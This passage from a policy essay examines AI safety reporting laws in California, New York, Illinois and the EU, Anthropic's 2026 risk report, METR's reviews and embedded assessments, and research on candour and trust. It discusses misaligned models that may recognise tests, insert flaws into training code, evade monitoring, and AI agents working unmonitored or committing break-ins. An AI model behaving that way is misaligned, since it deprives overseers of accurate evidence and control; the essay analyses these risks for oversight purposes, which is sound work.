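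Politicians and companies then called for stronger rules. In August, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI wanted the state to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards. The company had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. In September, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, these laws govern who may carry out an audit and how, but do not require any developer to have one. An executive order later that month brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing approved verifiers inside frontier companies.

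*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later laws. It also recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The group that wrote the report had close ties to the subject, and one member has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic. The report's case for gathering evidence first is reasonable, but it depends on the state receiving that evidence. The most important incident of 2026, which happened that summer, fell outside the reporting rule, and the public heard about it from the victim.

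### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law closely follows California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended, final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million match California's, as does most of what a developer must publish: a framework, a transparency report with each new model and, from large developers, summaries of risk assessments. The redaction rule, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, also matches California's, including the requirement that a company keep the full text for five years. New York also adopted California's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

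The main difference is how quickly a developer must report a critical safety incident, which is within 72 hours. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) explains that this period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred or has reasonable grounds to believe so, which means it cannot wait to finish its investigation. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert public safety authorities within 24 hours.

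New York's shorter, 72-hour deadline helps only if the event counts as an incident. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the amendment aligned some key definitions with California's. If New York's officials read the definition of an incident as Snow did, developers would not have to report a repeat of the Hugging Face attack there either.

New York may do better because it will have an office to read the reports. The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the state's financial regulator, will receive them and can write detailed rules. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced models independently and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. DIGIT must also publish an annual report that summarises incidents and recommends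 changes to the act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

The office also has more control over the schedule for confidential summaries of risk from internal use. These are due every three months, as in California, unless a different schedule is set. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes a clause that requires the office's agreement to any different schedule, whereas in California the developer can choose one itself.

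Infobae reports that Hochul put penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a cap of $1 million per violation. No developer has yet had to file a safety report under the act. The state has opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

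Illinois has since gone further than California or New York on verification. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, large developers must hire independent auditors every year, starting in 2028, to check that the developers follow their own frameworks. The developers will publish a redacted summary and give state officials the full audit, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

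### The European Union's Code of Practice

The AI Act is the binding law in Europe, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with it. Signing the code is voluntary; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still show the European Commission that it meets the act's requirements. These requirements have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the act gave the Commission the power to impose fines from 2 August 2026.

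The safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. For each such model, the developer writes a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these companies. The report is much fuller than anything California requires. In it, the developer describes the model and how it was made, explains why it considers the risks acceptable and states what would make that reasoning fail. The report also includes evaluation results, with a random sample of the model's answers, and any reports by outside evaluators.

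These requirements partly meet O'Neill's test. An official who has sample answers can check whether the developer has interpreted a test result correctly, and one who knows what would undermine the argument can watch for it. The AI Office normally receives the unredacted report by the time the model goes on sale. The developer must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

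The EU requires developers to disclose much less to the public than to its regulator. They must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out commercially sensitive material. California gives the public more, since it requires publication with every new model, but the EU's regulator gets far more information than California's.

The EU's incident rule is also broader. Charnock and colleagues note that developers have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity. The code sets two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The five-day rule covers cyberattacks involving a developer's model, so it fits an attack like the one on Hugging Face much better than SB 53 does. Whether the EU could enforce the rule would depend on which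 models were involved and whether they were on the European market.

The European Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information. For a company with annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so it would need to prove 600 violations to reach the same sum.

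### Fuller proposals

Two groups of researchers have suggested what more complete disclosures would contain. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) divides the information by who should receive it. Only governments would learn about development and deployment, including current and planned training runs. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to other developers and to independent experts in universities and civil society. A developer would receive its competitors' safety information only if it shared its own.

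Unlike SB 53, this scheme would have developers report near misses (harms that could have happened but did not), cybersecurity incidents that injured nobody, and occasions when their internal procedures failed or went unused. Under the paper's proposal, an agency receiving these reports would need to keep them secure, understand them, have the authority to act on them and be independent enough to do so.

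The general public is not among the recipients. Three of the paper's ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so some preference for private channels is unsurprising. There is also a good reason for it, because evidence that a model can help make a weapon is an information hazard. If the government ignored a warning, citizens would have to rely on the experts to object. The categories also overlap, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. A technique that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, and it isn't obvious whether a developer should share it with competitors.

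Charnock and colleagues focus on internal deployment because existing laws require reports about it without specifying what the reports should contain. They count a model already on public sale as internally deployed if the developer also uses it for sensitive work, such as writing training code or testing other models. They group their questions under four headings and consider what a developer risks by answering.

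| Subject | Examples of what to disclose | Risks of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the internal model relates to those on sale; its scores on tests of AI research skill; its share of the company's internal computing | Competitors learn the company's research strategy and may speed up their own work |
| Usage | The tasks it does; whether it works without human direction for seconds, hours or days; how much of its work experts review | Competitors learn trade secrets, and high autonomy attracts public criticism |
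| Safeguards | Monitoring and controls; whether staff have tried to fool the monitors; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; what staff will do if the model behaves worryingly | The company looks careless, or avoids examining itself so that it has nothing bad to report |

The hardest risk to deal with is that a developer that must publish every weakness it finds has a reason to look less hard. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers could agree to keep such findings confidential, which might make companies more open with them. Most of their other remedies change when information is released or how detailed it is. For instance, a company could disclose a model's lineage to auditors immediately and to the public a little later, or publish a trend in computing use without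 the raw figures.

They would start with four disclosures that they think would place little burden on developers: which behaviours a developer watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ in ability from the ones it sells, what safeguards it has, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use of models changed significantly.

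Charnock and colleagues also think that the written record leaves developers with only weak incentives to mislead. That seems optimistic, because a false report harms a company only if somebody eventually sees the evidence, and they concede that outsiders without access can confirm little. In terms of the unravelling argument, E can still claim a 10. Compulsory reports need an outside check like the one METR has begun to make of Anthropic's.

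### An example: the model that writes the training code

Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer, active in California and New York and signed up to the EU code, starts using an unreleased model to write its training code. The model's share of that code rises from 20 to 80 per cent. Engineers used to read every change and now read one in ten. The company plans to start selling the model in September. Nothing has gone wrong, but a mistake in this code, or a flaw deliberately inserted by a misaligned model, could affect every later model.

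In California the public would probably learn nothing in March, because the transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party. People could read the company's framework, which must explain in general terms how it manages risk from internal use. If the company materially changed the framework to allow the new arrangement, it would have 30 days to publish and justify the change. Otherwise, the first report on the model would come in September, and the act does not require it to cover what the model did inside the company.

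The Office of Emergency Services would hear sooner, but perhaps not much sooner. The next summary it receives could be up to three months away, or longer if the company had chosen a slower schedule. The summary would describe the company's assessment of catastrophic risk, but it would not have to mention the 80 per cent or the one in ten. If the assessment concluded that the risk was low, the office might read that conclusion without learning that the company had changed how it writes its training code. The act does not give the office power to demand the evidence behind the conclusion.

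SB 53 does not require management to tell the board, but it does give directors one source of information that OpenAI's board lacked in 2023. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel for employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. If a safety reviewer reported through this channel that engineers had stopped reading most of the code, the directors should hear of it within three months. An ordinary engineer who noticed the same thing might not have the right to use the channel, because managing those risks might not be part of their job.

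The public would learn no more in New York than in California. DIGIT would receive a similar quarterly summary, but the company would need DIGIT's consent to report less often. DIGIT has its own technical advisers, so it may be more likely to ask how the company writes its code. The 72-hour rule would not apply, because a change in working practice is not an incident. The RAISE Act has no counterpart to California's whistleblower channel, so directors would depend on management for information.

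The EU would eventually get the best account. A model report must cover how the developer has used the model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The AI Office should therefore learn in September that the model had been writing training code. By then the model would have been shaping its successors for six months. Before September the Office might know only that the model existed, because the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meant for the European market will pass the computing threshold. European citizens might see a summary, but it could leave out the model's work on training code. The code of practice also requires the company to make someone at or near board level responsible for overseeing systemic risk, so at least one director or committee ought to be asking about such changes.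 However, it sets no deadline for telling them about this one.

Under the scheme of Charnock and colleagues, the jump from 20 to 80 per cent would count as a significant change, and the company would report it to the regulator in March. In the report, the company would give the proportion of changes that a human expert had reviewed and explain how it monitored the rest. An official who knew that engineers were reviewing one change in ten could ask how many mistakes they had found, and why the company thought the unreviewed changes were better.

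## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's review of them

A minister probably cannot judge the technical evidence in a developer's argument about the safety of its models. But she can find out which claims the conclusion depends on, what the developer admits it does not know, and whether anyone outside the company has seen the evidence and published an opinion. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good test case because METR has reviewed two of its three main parts.

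### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic published the document on 14 August and that it covers the period up to 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

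That rating depends on eight claims. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong capabilities for acting covertly, and it expects little harm from the misbehaviour it already knows about. It may also have missed flaws that are pervasive, affecting the model almost everywhere, or that appear only in certain contexts. It thinks a severe pervasive flaw is very unlikely and expects little harm from context-dependent flaws. It considers its safeguards likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent flaws, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from a pervasive flaw. Finally, it claims that it has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

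Even a layperson can see a weak point here. If the safeguards are only somewhat likely to stop a model with a pervasive flaw, the low rating must depend heavily on the model having no such flaw or being too limited to do much with it.

Anthropic offers four kinds of evidence that the hidden flaw does not exist: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, how it trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. It judges the flaw "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each kind alone, and "very unlikely" based on all four together.

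Moderate evidence can add up to a strong conclusion in this way only if the four kinds do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that each would miss a hidden flaw three times in ten. If the misses are unrelated, all four will miss it in fewer than one case in a hundred (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081). If they share a cause, the figure could be close to three in ten. One possible shared cause is a model that behaves well because it recognises a test, which would mislead Anthropic about its earlier models as well as its current ones. Anthropic lists this as a limitation and concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

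The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review deserves little weight on this question, since a misaligned model might have its own reasons to approve the assessment.

The public does not see the whole argument. In an earlier risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had removed text that would make misuse more likely, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. These grounds are reasonable, and SB 53 allows similar ones, but readers cannot tell whether the removed text would have changed their minds.

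### Why METR agreed

METR published its opinion of the misalignment argument on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

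The three reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version, which contained examples that the public could not see. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR evidence that weakened its own case, but the public version had a serious flaw because it left readers with too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

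Two people can agree on the size of a risk but disagree about almost all the assumptions behind it. The example below uses invented figures and treats the risk as the product of three probabilities: that a model has a hidden flaw, that a flawed model could cause a catastrophe, and that the safeguards then fail.

| Who is estimating, and when | Hidden flaw | Capable of catastrophe | Safeguards fail | Overall risk |
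|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, current model | 1% | 20% | 40% | 0.08% |
| Reviewer, current model | 10% | 1% | 80% | 0.08% |
| Developer, more capable model | 1% | 50% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Reviewer, more capable model | 10% | 50% | 80% | 4% |

Today the developer and the reviewer would report the same low estimate. After a large jump in capability, the reviewer's estimate would be twenty times the developer's. METR's reasoning resembles the reviewer's, so its agreement with Anthropic applies to the models of July 2026 and is much less reassuring about later ones.

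Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's document and ran no tests for the review, so they could find gaps in the reasoning and awkward examples, but not problems that Anthropic had overlooked or left out.

### What a minister reading the summary would have missed

In August, a minister who read only Anthropic's summary would have learned that the risk had risen from very low to low. She would not have known that METR, which had read the fuller text, thought the monitoring was weaker than it looked and agreed with the rating mainly because of the models' limits. METR's review came out 97 days after the date the rating applied to. If the minister had used the rating to decide how soon to prepare for more dangerous models, she might have thought she had more time than METR's reasoning implied.

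She would also have underestimated how fast those limits were receding. In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the danger that AI speeds up its own development. METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report, so comparing the two reports would not have been straightforward.

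METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A minister needs this figure most if limited capability is the main reason for calling a risk low.

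The public document already contained some of the bad news. The Next Web argued that most coverage led with the misalignment rating and missed the more serious disclosure that, for eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had not covered a large body of contractors' conversations. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz drew attention to a case of AI agents working unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Readers can learn more about how carefully a company works from such facts about its development history than from a one-word rating.

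A minister without technical training could usefully have asked Anthropic in August what would have to change for the rating to stop being true, and whether any of the withheld passages weakened the case.

### Access, redaction and payment

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outsiders more access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. The journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports that the six get company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

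| Arrangement | What outsiders see | The developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal version of one report | Could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks | Could redact any non-public information, and redacted a great deal |
| METR staff resident at Anthropic | Nearly what the company's own risk team sees | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |
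| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | What falls within each group's agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

On paper, Anthropic's terms for the six are more generous than OpenAI's, though its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI has admitted more groups, which limits the influence of any one friendly assessor, but a scope agreed in advance can keep an assessor away from the problem. The Hugging Face investigation, for example, did not cover OpenAI's response. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that METR and Redwood Research also spent only six days on site and could not query the model involved. The investigators had so much material that they relied on AI agents for a substantial part of the analysis, and the agents were often unreliable.

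Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors see whatever employees doing similar work can see, and that developers explain any refusal of a request. They want assessments to run continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents.

Giving an outside assessor access can help uncover incidents before the assessor has read anything. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to give METR, it came across a set that the search had missed and that contained a fourth case, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This case dated from January, but the company had told members of Congress that the earliest incident happened in April. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, those members had already asked Anthropic to publish METR's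 findings in full and objected to how much the company was withholding from them.

Redaction rights matter most when the findings are commercially valuable, as they were in November. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

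Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the danger METR was worried about. If he is right, the evidence is an information hazard as well as a trade secret. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much safety and commercial secrecy each influenced the redactions, particularly since Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

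METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, according to KSL, but AI companies give it access to their models and credits for using them, which it also uses in its own research. METR's rule doesn't show how OpenAI's other three assessors are paid. Taxpayers fund public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos Preview in April.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and imposing a waiting period on people who move between auditors and developers. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal, though that is no reason to doubt the argument about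 payment.

### Four levels of public reporting

Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of disclosure after an embedded assessment:

1. Nobody outside learns anything about the review.
2. The public learns that a review took place, but not what it found.
3. The assessor's findings appear in a summary.
4. The assessor publishes a detailed report.

Disclosing only that a review took place may be worse for the public than disclosing nothing, because the developer gets credit for inviting an assessor regardless of what the assessor found. A summary of the findings is better, but readers have to trust whoever wrote it, as they did with OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale investigation.

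Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. Each would cover the scope of the work, the findings and evidence, the main uncertainties and any advice the developer had not yet acted on. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not criticism merely because it was unfavourable, and the assessor would state whether the redactions affected the conclusions. METR followed much of this advice in its November assessment, but readers still could not see most of the best evidence. A detailed report can therefore be hard to check, and readers learn this from the assessor's statement about redactions.

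Publication is also a slow way to deal with an urgent problem. The paper proposes making a senior employee responsible for responding to the findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, then to government if those bodies fail to act. An assessor who could report to the board in this way could have settled the GPT-4 Turbo question for OpenAI's directors in 2023.

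### The dismissals at OpenAI

Documents only take an assessor so far. She also needs engineers to tell her which documents to ask for and what they leave out.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was the way of communicating with METR, but that talking to METR was the job.

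These accounts partly overlap. OpenAI could have had a sensible rule about confidential material, and the researchers could have broken it while doing what they believed was their job. To decide whether dismissal was fair, an outsider would need to see the messages, the policy and how OpenAI had treated others who broke it.

The dismissals could make staff less frank with assessors even if OpenAI's account of them is correct. An engineer who fully believes that account still knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over how they handled information, and that one of them connects this to METR. If she is unsure what she may tell an assessor, it is safer to say little. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Their fear is plausible, but they are in a dispute with their former employer,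 and the letter doesn't show what the remaining staff will say.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned the same week. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, reproduces a statement in which he wrote that the companies building AI were not being nearly careful enough, and that rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture. An official who had read only the reports could not have known that their lead writer thought this.

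About five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI's agreement with METR gave the group a formal place inside the company. This could help staff speak frankly if the terms are clear. Staff would need written assurance that they may answer any question within the assessment's scope without a manager present, and that the assessor is responsible for keeping their answers confidential. The assessors could then report how many people had agreed to talk and whether the company had refused any interviews. Without such terms, an assessor working inside the company could still hear only what management was willing to let her hear.

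### Whether a friendly assessor can be believed

Critics object that METR is too close to Anthropic to judge it. The Blaze's opinion article *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) repeats a New York Post claim that METR grew out of an organisation led by a former housemate and colleague of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It also repeats the Post's claim that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had close ties as a student to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supporters at Anthropic too. The article suggests, without evidence, that these ties invite fraud and corruption, and it does not identify any finding that METR softened.

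METR's need for access is a stronger basis for the objection than anyone's friendships. The companies decide whether METR gets that access, and even an honest assessor in that position may choose gentler words. People who share a developer's general outlook may also share its blind spots. More people hear that a respected outsider agrees the risk is low than hear that the report could not rule out misalignment.

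Anthropic has given up some control over who reviews it. The company says that in April it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies, to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. But this power protects the public only when the trustees use it, and thezvi noted that they had not requested a review of the August report.

METR's defenders can point to its published reviews. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 but called several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. METR's two reviews that autumn were also critical. Anthropic kept giving METR access after the earlier criticism, and on better terms, which is some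 evidence that METR did not have to flatter the company to be invited back.

A minister can inspect this record without understanding machine learning, and it is fairly good evidence against the charge of cronyism. It does not show that METR found everything. In all four reviews, METR either agreed in substance that the current risk was low or did not establish that it was high. Nobody will learn whether that judgement was right unless something goes wrong or another group looks at the same evidence.

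Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance to describe how much a review can establish. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Under that rule, METR's agreement about misalignment would expire once Anthropic had a substantially more capable model, and the company could no longer quote it.

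They would also let boards, and in some cases regulators, read the full audit while the public gets a redacted one. That would solve much of the problem with METR's November assessment. McCandlish justified the redactions by saying that other developers could use the evidence to go faster, but this concern doesn't apply to regulators, who aren't building competing models. Officials with technical advisers and a duty of confidentiality could read the evidence withheld from the public and tell their minister whether they agreed with METR's conclusion.

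## Experiments on candour and trust

Developers and officials often fear that the public will trust them less if they share bad or uncertain news. Real events can't show whether they are right, because nobody can rerun them with a different message. OpenAI's staff might have sided with the board in 2023 if the directors had given examples, but there is no way to check. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages and then compare the groups' answers, so a clear difference probably comes from the message.

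Researchers have mostly run experiments on candour and trust with vaccines and official statistics, and only occasionally with AI. They measure three things that are easy to confuse. Acceptance is willingness to use something or go along with it, such as getting a vaccine. Trust in a claim is the belief that a particular figure is right, and trust in a source is the belief that the people behind the figure are honest and competent. A single message can raise one and lower another.

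### Open and vague messages about vaccines

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested whether health authorities should be open about a vaccine's faults. After registering their hypotheses, they showed messages about a vaccine to more than 13,000 people in representative samples of Danes and Americans. Some messages were vague and reassuring, and others described specific features, either favourable or unfavourable.

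In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns used messages about a hypothetical vaccine, since it would have been unethical to mislead people about a real one during a pandemic. A vague message said, for example, that the vaccine was "sufficiently effective" or that its side effects were "acceptable". An open, unfavourable message said that it was less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine.

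People who read the unfavourable facts became less willing to have the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to have the vaccine, and it reduced their trust in the authorities and made them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

These results make sense if we consider acceptance and trust separately. Someone who learns that a vaccine is less safe than a flu jab has a good reason to want it less. But she has also seen the authority volunteer a fact that hurts its own campaign, which gives her a reason to believe it next time. The word "acceptable" gives her no new reason to want the vaccine, and she may wonder what the authority is leaving out. Petersen and colleagues drew on research into the psychology of conspiracy beliefs, which predicts that a lack of openness causes this kind of suspicion.

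Stedtnitz and colleagues also describe the open but unfavourable messages as "barely more damaging" to people's willingness than the vague ones, so an official who is vague to protect uptake gains very little.

Petersen argued in *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* (Medical Xpress, 2021) that openness secures long-term trust, which authorities will need for revaccination or the next health crisis. This is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it, because participants answered survey questions about a hypothetical vaccine. A real side effect in their family might matter more to people than how openly the authority had warned of it.

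Calling an AI developer's safeguards "appropriate" offers the same kind of reassurance as calling a vaccine's side effects "acceptable". A more candid developer would say, for instance, which conversations its filters against biological weapons had missed and for how long. If officials react as the Danes and Americans did, this candour will make them less keen on the product but improve their opinion of the company. That tradeoff is awkward for a developer, which makes money when its products are accepted, but it may be good for everyone else. Lower uptake of a useful vaccine can lead to deaths, whereas a government that is slower to adopt a risky model may be doing what the evidence warrants.

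Openness may also help most with sceptics. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared a message persuading people to have a COVID vaccine with a balanced account of the evidence. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, British adults found the balanced message no less trustworthy overall, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. A second study, on nuclear power, had similar results.

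A survey of vaccine sceptics suggests that confusing communication can damage trust, as can leaving out facts. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* covers 763 people who were hesitant about COVID vaccines. Almost 35 per cent (265 people) said that what scientists and politicians told them about COVID had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265, about 91 per cent blamed communication they could not understand, and about 61 per cent felt that key information was missing. These are people's own explanations for their distrust, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment. Still, they suggest that a company could damage trust by answering a minister's question with a long technical report.

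### Ranges and words

Much of what developers know about their models is uncertain as well as unfavourable. Researchers have therefore asked whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust, and whether the effect depends on how people admit it.

Studies of candour and trust usually give the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. A d of 0 means the message made no difference to the average answer. If the answers follow a bell curve and d is 0.2, a random member of the higher-scoring group will outscore a random member of the other group about 56 times in 100, instead of 50. At a d of 0.5, it is about 64 times in 100.

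van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read instead that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

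On average, people rated their trust in the figure at 4.52 when it was given alone, 4.31 with the range, and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop with the range was small enough to be chance. Trust in the writers of the report was almost the same with the range (4.58) as with the bare figure (4.55), but lower with the sentence (4.19). Pooling all four experiments gave the following effects, compared with a bare figure.

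| What the text added to the figure | How uncertain the figure seemed (d) | Trust in the figure (d) | Trust in its source (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03, not significant |
| A sentence saying it could be higher or lower | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

When the figure was given with a range, people understood that it was uncertain and trusted it slightly less, which is reasonable, but they did not lose trust in the people who produced it. A sentence saying that the figure was uncertain reduced trust in both, perhaps because it left readers to guess how wrong the figure might be. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range conveys precision, so readers are less likely to mistake an admission of uncertainty for incompetence.

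Small differences in how the uncertainty was written also mattered. In the third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not significantly reduce their trust in the figure, but adding "±99,000", which means the same thing, did. Adding the word "estimated" had no effect, because people who read it thought the figure just as certain as those who saw the figure alone.

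Readers were also poor at judging how much uncertainty a range implied. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, and people thought the figure was about equally uncertain. They may not have known what counts as a wide range for unemployment. A minister reading a range for a model's success rate at hacking would have the same difficulty, so the developer should tell her whether the range is unusually wide and what she would do differently if the true rate were at the low end or the high end.

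The topic of the fourth experiment was migration, on which British opinion is divided. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures and the civil servants less from the start, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

Van der Bles and colleagues ran an experiment in a live article on the BBC News website in October 2019. Some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9 per cent, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered the survey, the range made the figure seem a little less certain (d = 0.19). It had no detectable effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist, or on readers' mood. These readers already thought well of the statisticians, rating their trustworthiness at 5.28 out of seven, and a range of 0.2 percentage points either side of the estimate was unlikely to alarm them.

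Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test, on COVID, in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020. Everyone read that about 17 per cent of people in their seventies who caught the virus needed hospital care. Some also saw the range, 10 to 34 per cent, and others read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

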